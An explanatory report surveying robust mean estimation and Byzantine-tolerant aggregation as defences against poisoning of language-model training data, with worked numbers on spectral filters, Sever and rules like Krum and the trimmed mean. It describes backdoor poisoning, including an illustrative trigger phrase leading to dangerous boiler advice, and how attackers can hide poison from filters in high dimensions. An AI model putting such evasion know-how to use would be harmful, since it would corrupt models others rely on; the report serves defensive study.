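# Can robust statistics bound the damage from a few poisoned contributors to language-model training data?

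## What poisoning is and what a bound on its damage would say

In a data poisoning attack, someone who can write part of a machine-learning model's training data chooses that part so that the trained model misbehaves. The earliest known case, according to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025), was a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, let it learn from the people who talked to it, and took it down in less than a day. The problem is larger in scale for large language models, because their developers gather text from almost anyone who publishes it.

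Robust statistics studies how to make estimates from partly corrupt data. It has produced bounds guaranteeing that if no more than a given fraction of the data is corrupt, the estimate is off by no more than a given amount, whatever the corrupt data look like. An experiment is weaker because it shows only what one particular attack did. Whether a developer of language models could have such a bound depends on how data get into a model, what the attacker can do, and how the error is defined.

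### How contributors' data enter a model

A language model is a very large function that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes roughly as follows. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions with good answers. In preference training, which comes next, people called raters compare two of the model's answers and record which is better, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer.

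The stages differ greatly in size. For Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 45 billion tokens of post-training data, a ratio of about 130 to 1. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples and 260,000 preference pairs in the open datasets for Olmo's later stages.

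Training works in much the same way throughout. For any piece of text, calculus gives a list of numbers, one per parameter, for how each parameter should change from its current value so that the model fits the text slightly better. This list is the text's gradient. (Textbooks give it the opposite sign, as the direction in which the error grows, and then subtract it.) The training software averages the gradient over a batch of text, uses the average to move all the parameters a small step, and goes on to the next batch. Larger batches make the average less noisy. In the pretraining runs of *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build open search agents, the batch size grew from 262,144 tokens to 2,097,152.

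El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, write the same procedure out by contributor. A contributor is a person, account, website or rater that supplies training data and counts as one unit. If there are N of them, and gₙ stands for the gradient on the data of contributor n, then the direction of a step is

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

and training is, in their words, "the (repeated) averaging of user-specific vectors". Two qualifications apply. In their formula a contributor with more text has a longer vector and so more weight, and any one batch is only a sample from the full average. Preference training can also be less direct. In one common version the raters' choices train a separate reward model, which then scores the language model's answers, so the raters' data enter an average one step removed from the model that people use.

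Robust statistics is relevant to poisoning because of this averaging. A single vector, if it is long enough, can move an ordinary average to any value. Robust mean estimation is the problem of estimating the average of the honest vectors when an attacker has replaced a few and we don't know which. A training step looks like an instance of this problem.

Training text comes from many kinds of contributors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that half the text used to train PaLM, a Google model from 2022, was social-media conversation, 27 percent was web pages and 4 percent was from Wikipedia. Such corpora also include personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write something that ends up in one, as the AI company Anthropic notes in its account of a poisoning experiment. Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can also buy a few of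 the listed domains and change what is on them. Fine-tuning data often come from crowdsourcing or open-source volunteers, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these sources as an attacker's point of entry at that stage.

### Corrupted fraction and heterogeneity

Suppose a company trains a small model for heating engineers on text from 1,000 websites. An attacker controls ten of them and uses their text to make the trained model misbehave, so these ten are poisoned contributors. The corrupted fraction, written ε, is the share of units the attacker controls, and its value depends on what counts as a unit. The attacker controls 1 percent of contributors in this example. If each honest site has 200 pages and each of the attacker's sites has one, the attacker controls about 0.005 percent of documents.

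The other 990 sites are honest but differ from one another. Some are for plumbers and some for tenants, one sells boilers, and a few are wrong. Such differences among honest contributors are called heterogeneity. El-Mhamdi and colleagues distinguish two sources of it. First, people disagree, so they would finish the sentence "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names however much they wrote. Second, most people supply very little text compared with the number of parameters in the model, so even two people with identical views and habits would produce different gradients by chance.

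The standard measure of how much honest contributors' gradients differ, given in *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023), is their average squared distance from the honest average. The usual assumption is that this number stays below some fixed ceiling G² for all parameter values. *Robust Distributed Learning* shows that no fixed ceiling works even for some simple regression problems, and allows the ceiling to rise with the length of the average honest gradient. When G is near zero, the honest gradients lie close together and a strange one is easy to spot, but a large G makes it easier for an attacker's gradient to pass as honest.

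### What the attacker can do

In robust statistics the attacker usually replaces examples. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define the strongest version. The attacker inspects all n honest examples and replaces up to εn of them with anything at all, and the algorithm receives the result with the changes unmarked. The fraction ε has to be below one half, since otherwise the attacker's data could pass for the honest majority. The corrupted fraction at which no guarantee remains possible is called the breakdown point, and it can be lower than one half. In Peter Huber's older and weaker model, the attacker only adds bad data, without seeing the good data. Someone who plants pages for a web crawler falls between the two models, because they can read other people's pages but can't delete them.

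Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also let the attacker alter examples freely, but they fix the number of altered examples, whereas the statisticians fix the fraction of the data. A fixed number is a natural choice for web data, because an attacker's effort would not obviously grow with the size of someone else's corpus.

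A different attacker controls f of the N contributors and decides everything they supply, and the developer does not know which contributors these are. This threat model suits cases where the developer can tell who sent what, as when raters have accounts, and it lets a defence treat all of one contributor's data as a block.

In theory, the most powerful attacker is one who sends gradients directly. In some distributed training, participants keep their data on their own machines and send only gradients to a central server, so a cheating participant can send any vector, including one that no dataset would produce. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, a term that covers broken machines as well as malicious people. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) compares this attacker with a data poisoner,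 who fabricates a dataset but then follows the training procedure. The Byzantine participant can choose a new vector at every step after seeing the effect of the last one, so the attack seems more harmful but also more likely to draw suspicion. A poisoner can hand over the whole dataset for inspection, show that every computation on it was correct, and insist that the data are genuine.

Any poisoned dataset yields some sequence of gradients, so a defence that limits the damage from any gradients f participants could send also limits the damage from their poisoned data. However, a developer who collects text and trains in-house can receive malicious text but never a malicious gradient, so this defence may burden them with protection against something that can't happen.

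All of this concerns attacks on training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, "model poisoning", for attacks in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and passes on the finished model. More careful averaging by the victim does not help against these attacks, because the victim did not do the training.

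### Four meanings of damage

NIST sorts poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes the model worse overall. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes it misbehave only when the input contains a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Many of the theorems, however, are about the position of an average, which no attacker cares about for its own sake. "The damage is at most X" can therefore refer to at least four quantities, and all four kinds of damage can occur in the heating model.

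Damage can be measured at a single training step, as the distance between the honest sites' average gradient and the vector the training software uses in its place. Suppose that for one parameter the gradients of 990 honest sites average 0.2, and those of ten poisoned sites average 5.2. The plain average over all thousand is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 5.2 = 0.25, so the attacker has moved it by 0.05. In general, a plain average moves by the poisoned fraction ε times the distance between the poisoned mean and the honest mean, and averaging doesn't limit that distance. Robust estimators replace the plain average with an estimate that the attacker can move only a limited amount. A spectral filter, for instance, removes the points responsible for the largest variance.

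Honest loss is the model's average error on the honest contributors' data. Allouah and colleagues call a training method resilient if its final model's honest loss is within a stated amount of the lowest achievable. If the best possible model for the 990 honest sites has an honest loss of 2.50, and training on all thousand sites produces a model with 2.51, the damage is 0.01. This comparison is rarely possible for neural networks because nobody can find the best possible model. The usual target is instead a point where the average honest gradient is close to zero, so no small change to the model would reduce honest loss much.

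Now suppose that on the attacker's ten sites the made-up phrase "winter protocol nine" always precedes dangerous advice to cap the boiler's relief valve. In the company's tests, the finished model recommends capping the valve 95 times in 100 when the prompt contains the phrase, and never when it doesn't. This specific hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and its damage is measured as a rate. Souly and colleagues, who needed only 250 documents for one kind of backdoor, measured others by three rates: how often the behaviour appears with the trigger phrase, how often it stays away without it, and how often it stays away when the prompt contains a similar but different phrase. A careful attacker wants all three to be high, because a model that misbehaves on ordinary prompts will not pass routine testing.

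The last kind of damage is a changed answer to one prompt. For example, an engineer asks what to do about a dripping relief valve, with no trigger in the question. A model trained without the attacker's changes would answer "replace it", but the model trained with them answers "tighten it". A certificate is a proof that the answer to a given prompt cannot change unless the attacker alters at least k training examples, or the data from at least k contributors. If k is 25 contributors, an attacker who controls ten sites cannot have changed the answer, but if k is 4, the certificate doesn't rule it out. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adds a variant for generated text, which gives the number of alterations an attacker would need to make the model produce a particular harmful word or phrase.

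A bound on one of these quantities does not necessarily bound the others. They are measured in different units, and a theorem that limits "the error due to poisoning" usually bounds only one of them.

### Three positions and five questions

Some argue that robust estimation gives a usable bound, because efficient algorithms such as those Diakonikolas and Kane survey have an error that depends on the corrupted fraction and not on the number of dimensions. For a language model, the number of dimensions is the number of parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that no useful bound exists for large models, because the unavoidable error grows with heterogeneity and people's writing is extremely heterogeneous. Others would instead place the guarantee on the model's output. Ghitu and Wicker do this by extending a method of Levine and Feizi in which separate models, each trained on its own part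 of the data, vote on the answer.

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions. The first is whether an attacker who can only submit text is as powerful as one who can choose gradient vectors freely, as the impossibility results often assume. The second is whether a small shift in the average is harmless, since a limit on the shift is useful only if it is. The third is whether filters can distinguish poison from rare honest data. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that discarding outliers can amount to discarding the views of minorities. The fourth is how to estimate the corrupted fraction, which every bound needs. This requires counting contributors, and fake accounts are easy to create. Facebook reported removing around 6 billion of them in 2019 alone. The fifth is whether preference data are an easier case than the open web. A developer can know who its raters are and has hundreds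 of thousands of comparisons to protect instead of trillions of tokens, but honest raters disagree about which answer is better.

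## The case for a bound: estimating a mean when some data are corrupt

The main reason to hope for a usable bound is that two groups of computer scientists independently found fast algorithms for robust mean estimation in 2016. The error of these algorithms grows very little, or not at all, with the number of dimensions. No earlier estimator was known to be both fast and accurate in many dimensions.

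### Why the mean and the median fail in many dimensions

The difficulty appears even with the simplest kind of honest data. Suppose each honest vector has d coordinates, and each coordinate follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around its true mean with variance 1. An attacker adds vectors until they make up a fraction ε of the total, and we want to estimate the true mean.

In one dimension, the median works where the plain average fails. If 1 percent of the numbers are the attacker's, they do the most damage when they are all on the same side of the median. If they are all above it, about 50.5 percent of the honest numbers lie below the median, which makes it 0.013 too high. The error is the same whether the attacker's numbers are two units away or two billion.

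The obvious extension to many dimensions is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Every coordinate can then be off by 0.013, so by the Pythagorean theorem the estimate can be 0.013 × √d from the truth. For d = 10,000 that is about 1.3. In general the error is of order ε√d, and Diakonikolas and Kane point out that no amount of extra data reduces it. The same is true of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data.

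Throwing away distant vectors doesn't help much either. Each coordinate adds about 1 to an honest vector's squared distance from the mean, so in 10,000 dimensions honest vectors lie about 100 units from it. An attacker can place the planted 1 percent at that same distance, all in one direction, and move the plain average by a full unit without any planted vector looking unusually far away. If the planted vectors are shifted one unit along every coordinate, the coordinate-wise median does slightly worse than the plain average, with an error of 1.3 units against 1.0. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, simulated attacks of this kind and found that, with heavy corruption, the coordinate-wise median and several other classical estimators did worse than the plain mean.

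One classical estimator, John Tukey's median from 1975, avoids the factor √d. It is a point close to the median along every direction at once, not only along the coordinate axes, and for Gaussian data its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions. But there are infinitely many directions to check, and computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general. The known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with d.

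### Outliers that move the mean also raise the variance

The 2016 algorithms get around this by using variance to find the direction worth checking. Suppose the attacker's vectors, a fraction ε of the total, move the average by δ along some direction. To do that they must lie, on average, at least δ/ε from the true mean along that direction. Vectors that far out add at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction, and variance is something a computer can measure quickly.

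If an attacker places 1 percent of the points 10 units from the mean in one direction, the average moves by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The variance in that direction rises by about 0.01 × 10² = 1. If the variance of the clean data was 1, it has doubled, which is hard to miss with enough data. If the attacker places the points only 2 units away, the variance rises by only 0.04, which might go unnoticed, but the average moves by only 0.02. The shift is proportional to the distance, while the added variance is proportional to the distance squared, so an attacker who tries to do more harm quickly becomes easier to detect.

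The attacker could also scatter the planted vectors in random directions, 100 units out, where they would be indistinguishable from honest ones. But their effects on the average would largely cancel, so an estimator can safely leave them in. It only has to deal with outliers that shift the average in a similar direction.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, used this observation to design the first fast algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension d. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, achieved an error that grows only with √log d, which is about 3 for d = 10,000 and about 5 for d = 10 billion.

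Lai and his co-authors also described an attack that any such algorithm has to handle. The attacker can put a few vectors very far out on both sides of the mean, along some irrelevant direction. These raise the variance there without moving the average, so the direction of greatest variance no longer points towards the damage. Lai and colleagues' algorithm first removes, or gives less weight to, vectors that lie too far out. It then divides the space into the half of the directions with the most variance and the half with the least. Corrupt vectors cannot have shifted the average far in the low-variance half, so the plain average is good enough there. The algorithm repeats the procedure in the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. Their program took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 vectors in 500 dimensions.

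### The spectral filter

Most later work uses the spectral filter, which deals with the same trick by removing vectors and checking the rest again. Diakonikolas and Kane describe it as follows.

1. Compute the average of the current vectors, and their covariance matrix, from which one can read off the variance in any direction.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is greatest. The variance along it is the top eigenvalue of the matrix.
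3. If the top eigenvalue is no larger than honest data could plausibly produce, stop and return the plain average of the vectors that remain.
4. Otherwise, score each vector by its squared distance from the average along that direction. Keep the scores of the most extreme fraction ε of the vectors and set the others to zero.
5. Draw a random number between zero and the highest score, remove every vector whose score is at least that number, and return to step 1.

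Step 5 removes each vector with probability proportional to its score. When the top eigenvalue is well above the threshold, most of the excess must come from the planted vectors, which then hold at least half of the total score. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many planted vectors as honest ones. Since there are only εn planted vectors to remove, the honest losses are limited too. With probability at least two thirds, the filter keeps at least a fraction 1 − 6ε of the honest vectors throughout, or 94 percent when ε is 1 percent.

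So the filter discards some honest data by design. This does little harm to the estimated mean when the honest vectors form a single cluster, but it may matter a good deal when the outlying honest vectors come from a minority of contributors.

A simpler variant for Gaussian data compares the vectors along the suspicious direction with a bell curve and removes those beyond a point where there are far more than the curve predicts. At least two thirds of the vectors it removes in each round are the attacker's. In theory, an algorithm with the same guarantee can run in time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset, given an upper bound on the variance of the honest data, according to the summary of known results in *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption with Near-Linear Sample Complexity* (2026).

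### What the honest data must be like

None of this works for arbitrary honest data. The condition that the proofs rely on is stability, which means roughly that deleting any small part of the honest data changes neither its average nor its variance much. Diakonikolas and Kane define it for data scaled to have variance 1. A set S of honest vectors is (ε, δ)-stable if every subset S′ containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of S satisfies two requirements, in every direction:

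- the average of S′ is within δ of the true mean;
- the average squared distance of S′ from the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1.

The condition covers every large subset because the attacker may have deleted honest vectors, and the filter will delete more.

Stability turns the top eigenvalue into a guarantee. Consider the line that joins the average of the surviving honest vectors to the average of the planted ones, and let D be the distance between them. The variance of the whole dataset along this line has three parts: the spread of the honest vectors, the spread of the planted vectors, and a term ε(1 − ε)D² for the gap between the groups. Stability puts the honest spread at no less than about 1 − δ²/ε, and the planted spread cannot be negative. If the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, there is little room left for the gap, and D can be at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The planted vectors move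 the average by ε times D. The plain average is therefore within order

δ + √(ελ)

of the true mean, whatever the attacker did. When the filter stops, λ is small (of order δ²/ε), and the whole error is of order δ.

The smallest possible δ depends on how often honest data contain extreme values. The table gives the error under three assumptions and the number of vectors needed to reach it, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

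| Assumption about honest data | Order of error | At ε = 1% | Vectors needed | At d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1σ | d/ε | 1 million |
| Variance exactly 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | d/ε^(3/2) | 10 million |
| Variance exactly 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | d/ε² | 100 million |

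The filter's error bounds do not depend on the dimension. For Gaussian data with d = 10,000 and ε = 1 percent, the coordinate-wise median can be off by 1.3, and the filter by about 0.02 times a constant that the theorems do not specify. At a million dimensions, the median's error can reach 13, while the filter's bound does not change.

These rates are also close to the best possible. *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, gives a short argument for the first row. With ε = 1 percent, the argument compares two cases. In the first, every honest number is 0 and an attacker changes 1 percent of them to 10. In the second, there is no attacker, and 1 percent of the honest numbers really are 10. The true mean is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The variance of the honest numbers is below 1 in both, so both satisfy the assumption. Because the two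 datasets are identical, any estimator must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the cases. For general ε, the outlying value is 1/√ε and the two means differ by √ε.

These are the same numbers as in the earlier example, where 1 percent of the points sat 10 units away. Those points were easy to see because we knew the honest variance was 1 without them. If we know only that the honest variance is at most 1, a rare honest group can account for all of that variance.

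For Gaussian data the unavoidable error is of order ε, because two bell curves whose centres are that far apart overlap so much that an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the data can make either look like the other. More data does not reduce this error, whereas the error of an average of clean data shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The remaining factor √log(1/ε) seems to be unavoidable for fast algorithms. Diakonikolas and Kane report that, against an attacker who can also delete honest data, any improvement on it takes more than polynomial time, at least for a broad class of algorithms.

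The two better rates in the table require the covariance of the honest data to be known, and for real data it usually isn't. Anderson and Phillips tested how much this matters on data from language models. They ran 400 sentences using the word "field" in the sense of farmland through four small models and recorded each model's vector for the word (384 to 768 numbers). Then they replaced some of these with vectors for "field" as in a field of study. The standard filter failed badly on these vectors and did much worse than the plain average even without corruption. A variant that scores each vector along many directions at once came very close to the average of the clean data for all four models, as long as it stopped after removing twice the expected share of outliers. Filtering can therefore work on such data, but the choice of filter matters more than one would expect from theorems that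 give several filters the same guarantee.

### Sever: from averages to trained models

To protect a model during training, one could replace the average gradient at every step with a robust estimate. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed an algorithm that needs less computation. Sever trains a model in the ordinary way on all the data, including the poison, and only then looks for outliers. It computes the gradient of each training example at the trained model, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the examples whose gradients lie furthest out in that direction. It then retrains on the remaining data and repeats the process until there is nothing to remove.

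This works because ordinary training stops where the average gradient over all the data is close to zero. Suppose poison has moved the model to a point where the average honest gradient has length 0.5. The poisoned gradients must cancel it, so if they come from 1 percent of the examples, they must average 49.5 units in the opposite direction. They add about 25 to the variance along that line. The argument is the same as for mean estimation, with gradients as the vectors.

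The theorem has two main assumptions, which must hold at every setting of the parameters that training might reach. First, the honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction. This is a weaker condition than a limit on the heterogeneity measure G², because G² sums the variance over all directions, while σ² limits only the largest. Second, the average gradient of the honest examples in the dataset is within σ√ε of what it would be with unlimited honest data. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a model at which the average honest gradient has length at most order σ√ε, plus a term for incomplete training. With σ = 1 and ε = 1 percent, σ√ε is about 0.1, regardless of the number of parameters.

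For convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, this implies that the loss on honest data is close to the lowest achievable. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem guarantees only that the gradient of this loss is small, which is also true of some bad models.

Sever did better than the alternatives in experiments. In one test, researchers trained a spam filter on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron and added 1 percent of poisoned examples. Under the most damaging of the 96 attack settings they tried, the filter misclassified 7.3 percent of test emails with Sever, compared with between 13.4 and 20.5 percent with five other defences and with no defence. Training without any poison gave an error of 3 percent. With 3 percent poison, Sever's worst-case error rose to 13.5 percent. The first model classified some poisoned emails correctly, so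 their gradients were zero, and they stood out only after Sever had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4 percent or less.

The second test predicted the activity of drug candidates from 410 features. With 10 percent poison, the mean squared error was 1.42 for Sever and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences, compared with 1.23 without poison.

Both tests used linear models. The researchers also ran a simplified algorithm that removes a fixed share of the examples in each of a few rounds, and they set that share using the true value of ε, which a real developer would not know. The spam data had 5,116 features, more than the number of emails, so that result falls outside the conditions the theory requires. It is somewhat encouraging that the method worked without a guarantee, but the failure to meet those conditions is also an early sign of the main difficulty with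 very large models.

### Where dimension comes back

The error rates do not contain d, but the sample sizes do. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, write the two sources of error side by side. For honest data with variance at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error is of order

√ε + √(d/n).

The first term is the damage from corruption, and the second is ordinary sampling error, which would be there without any attacker. Requiring d/ε vectors just makes the second term as small as the first.

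When there are too few vectors, the filter can give a worse estimate than the plain average. Anderson and Phillips generated 500 vectors in 500 dimensions, 10 percent of them corrupt. The plain average was off by 2.5 and the standard filter by 13.5. The filter's threshold for the top eigenvalue was about 1.7, which suits very large samples. With as many dimensions as vectors, even clean data have a top eigenvalue near 4, so the filter treated clean data as corrupt and kept deleting vectors until hardly any remained. When they raised the threshold to account for this, the error fell to 1.07, about what one would get from averaging only the 450 clean vectors. The corrected filter therefore removed the attacker's influence and left the sampling error.

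The value of 4 comes from the theory of random matrices. Vershynin's *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives the largest singular value of an n × d table of independent standard Gaussian numbers as about √n + √d. Squaring this and dividing by n gives the top eigenvalue of n vectors of pure noise. For noise with variance σ² in every direction it is about

σ²(1 + √(d/n))².

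With n = d this is 4σ², although the true variance is σ² in every direction.

The following example applies this formula to a language model and is this report's own calculation, not a published result. It assumes a model with ten billion parameters (d = 10¹⁰) and a million contributors (n = 10⁶), each supplying one gradient, with honest gradients that are pure noise with σ = 1. Then √(d/n) is 100, and the top eigenvalue is about 101² = 10,201. If 1 percent of the contributors are poisoned and their gradients are displaced by 10 units in one direction, they add 1 to the variance in that direction, as before, which is too little to show in a top eigenvalue of about 10,201.

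Almost all of that background comes from the length of individual honest gradients. In ten billion dimensions, an honest gradient has a length of about √d = 100,000, so along its own direction it alone contributes 100,000² / 1,000,000 = 10,000 to the variance. Each honest contributor therefore looks like an outlier in some direction, because there are so few vectors relative to the number of dimensions.

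A filter for this setting would need a threshold above 10,201 to avoid deleting honest contributors indefinitely. If the data pass that test, we know only that the poisoned 1 percent have moved the average by at most about √(0.01 × 10,201), or 10 units, compared with 0.1 when data were plentiful. The ordinary sampling error is larger still, at 100 units.

An attack that shifts the estimated mean by 0.1 units, or by 10, can matter even though the sampling error is 100. The sampling error is spread over ten billion dimensions, so along any one direction fixed in advance it is only 1/√n = 0.001. The attacker's shift is all in one direction, where 0.1 is a hundred times the sampling error. Anyone who knew that direction could find the attack at once, because the variance along it would be 2 instead of 1. But the developer doesn't know the direction and has no way to find it among ten billion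 dimensions with only a million vectors.

Collecting enough data is not realistic at this size. With ε = 1 percent, the weakest assumption in the table requires about d/ε = 10¹² vectors. If the 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text for Olmo 3 came in documents of 1,000 tokens, there would be about 6 billion documents, too few by a factor of more than 100 even if each document counted as a separate unit. Memory is also an obstacle. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that all earlier algorithms with dimension-independent error kept the whole dataset in memory, which takes space of at least order d², or 10²⁰ numbers for ten billion parameters. Their algorithm reads the data once and needs memory only slightly more than proportional to d, but its guarantee requires about d²/ε vectors, or 10²² here.

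The calculation pessimistically assumes that honest gradients vary equally in all ten billion directions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021) replace d with an effective dimension, the total variance over all directions divided by the variance in the largest one. Suppose honest gradients had variance 1 in 10,000 directions and almost none in the rest. With a million contributors, the sampling error would be √(10,000/1,000,000) = 0.1, the same as the corruption error, and the filter would have a useful guarantee despite the ten billion parameters.

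But a low effective dimension is not enough by itself. If the total variance stayed at 10¹⁰ but was concentrated in those 10,000 directions, each would have a variance of a million. The sampling error would still be 100, and the corruption error σ√ε would rise from 0.1 to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, because an attacker's data could now pass for real differences between honest contributors. In their discussion of Sever, Diakonikolas and colleagues say that real data often have a few directions of large variance and many of small variance, and that they would like a version of the algorithm that uses this.

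## The case for a bound: training that tolerates malicious participants

Sever looks for outliers after training a model, whereas Byzantine-tolerant training protects every training step. Computer scientists developed it for distributed training with n participants, of whom up to f are Byzantine. *Robust Distributed Learning*, by Allouah and colleagues, describes the basic procedure. The server sends the current model to all participants, and each honest participant sends back the gradient computed on its own data. The server then combines the n vectors using an aggregation rule instead of a plain average, uses the result to move the parameters a small step, and repeats the process. A developer who trains in-house could do the same by computing one gradient per contributor.

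The theorems about this procedure bound either the honest loss at the end of training or the length of the average honest gradient, whatever the attackers send. The size of the bound depends on the aggregation rule and on how much the honest contributors differ from one another.

### What the rules do

Suppose 1,000 contributors, ten of them poisoned, each send a value for one parameter. Half of the 990 honest contributors send +1 and half send −1, so the honest average is 0.

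If the ten send a million each, the plain average is about 10,000. Krum, a 2017 rule, prevents this by returning a single contributor's vector, the one with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f nearest neighbours. A vector a million units out has almost no close neighbours, so Krum does not pick it. But Krum also ignores most of what the honest contributors sent. The geometric median uses every contributor's vector, and each in effect pulls on the median with the same force, however distant the vector is.

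*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses an example much like this one to show that both rules do badly when honest contributors disagree. Suppose the ten poisoned contributors send +1. Now 505 of the 1,000 values are +1, and Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all return +1. One poisoned contributor would have been enough to create that majority. The plain average, which includes no defence, is 0.01, so the three defences produce a hundred times as much error against this attack.

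The trimmed mean handles this case by discarding the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averaging the rest. Here it discards ten values of +1 and ten of −1, leaving 495 and 485, which average 0.0102. The result would be the same if the attackers had each sent a value of one million.

Clipping shortens any vector longer than a fixed length C to C before averaging. Ten contributors in 1,000 can then move the average by at most 0.02 × C. However, Lê-Nguyên Hoang has proved that neither clipping nor the geometric median protects even a linear model that has enough parameters. Clipping also shortens long honest vectors. A more careful version clips only the difference between each vector and a running estimate. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) describes an iterative clipping rule that adds momentum against attacks coordinated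 over time, such as a small push in the same direction at every step. With momentum, each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients, for example nine tenths of the previous average plus one tenth of the new gradient. This partly cancels the random noise in the honest gradients, which makes a steady push easier to distinguish from that noise.

*Fixing by Mixing* introduces nearest-neighbour mixing, a preparatory step that improves rules such as Krum and the geometric median. Mixing replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, itself included, and the rule is then applied to these averages. In the example, each +1 becomes the average of 505 values of +1 and 485 of −1, which is 0.02, and each −1 becomes exactly 0. This lowers the median from 1 to 0.02.

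Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging handles gradients with many dimensions. It considers every possible group of n − f contributors and averages the gradients of the group whose covariance has the smallest top eigenvalue. It uses the same idea as the spectral filter but needs no advance estimate of the variance of honest contributors' gradients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proposed it in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) and acknowledge that its running time is exponential in f. With ten poisoned contributors among 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups to try.

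### A common measure of robustness

The *Trilemma* paper also gives a definition that makes it possible to compare these rules. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and for every group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − mean of S‖² ≤ κ × (top eigenvalue of the covariance of S).

The inequality must hold for every group because the server has no way to identify the honest one. For the honest group, it limits the squared error to κ times the group's variance in the direction where that variance is largest, so a smaller κ means a better rule.

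*Fixing by Mixing* proves that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). To see why, take n = 1,000 contributors and f = 10, and suppose 990 contributors send 0 and ten send 1. If the honest group is the 990 zeros, its variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest group might instead be the ten ones and 980 of the zeros. Then the honest average is 10/990, or 0.0101, and the honest variance is about 0.01. The rule still returns 0, because it receives the same numbers, so its squared error is 0.000102. Dividing this by the variance gives 0.0102, which is 10/980, or f/(n − 2f). When f is small, this ratio is close to the corrupted fraction, ε = f/n. Taking the square root of the squared error gives an error of order σ√ε, as in robust mean estimation with bounded variance.

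The table gives the values of κ that the two papers prove, with r standing for f/(n − 2f).

| Rule | Proven κ | 10 poisoned in 1,000 | Order of computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.1 | dn² |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.1 | dn |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then geometric median | 8f/(n − f) × (κ of the median + 1) | 0.41 | dn² |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.062 | dn log n |
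| Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging | 4f/(n − f) × (1 + r)² | 0.041 | d³ × number of groups |
| Best possible | r | 0.010 | |

Only the value for smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging uses the definition above. The others use a weaker definition from *Fixing by Mixing*, which replaces the top eigenvalue with the total variance over all directions. The difference is large in many dimensions. If the honest gradients have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, the top eigenvalue is 1 and the total variance is 100. The trimmed mean can then be off by √(0.062 × 100), or 2.5, whereas the limit for smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging is √0.041, or 0.2. The trimmed mean's κ contains no d, but the total variance still introduces a factor of √d.

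The definition does not overcome the shortage of data either, even though it requires no minimum number of vectors. In the earlier example with ten billion parameters and a million contributors, even a rule with the best possible κ can be off by about 10 units.

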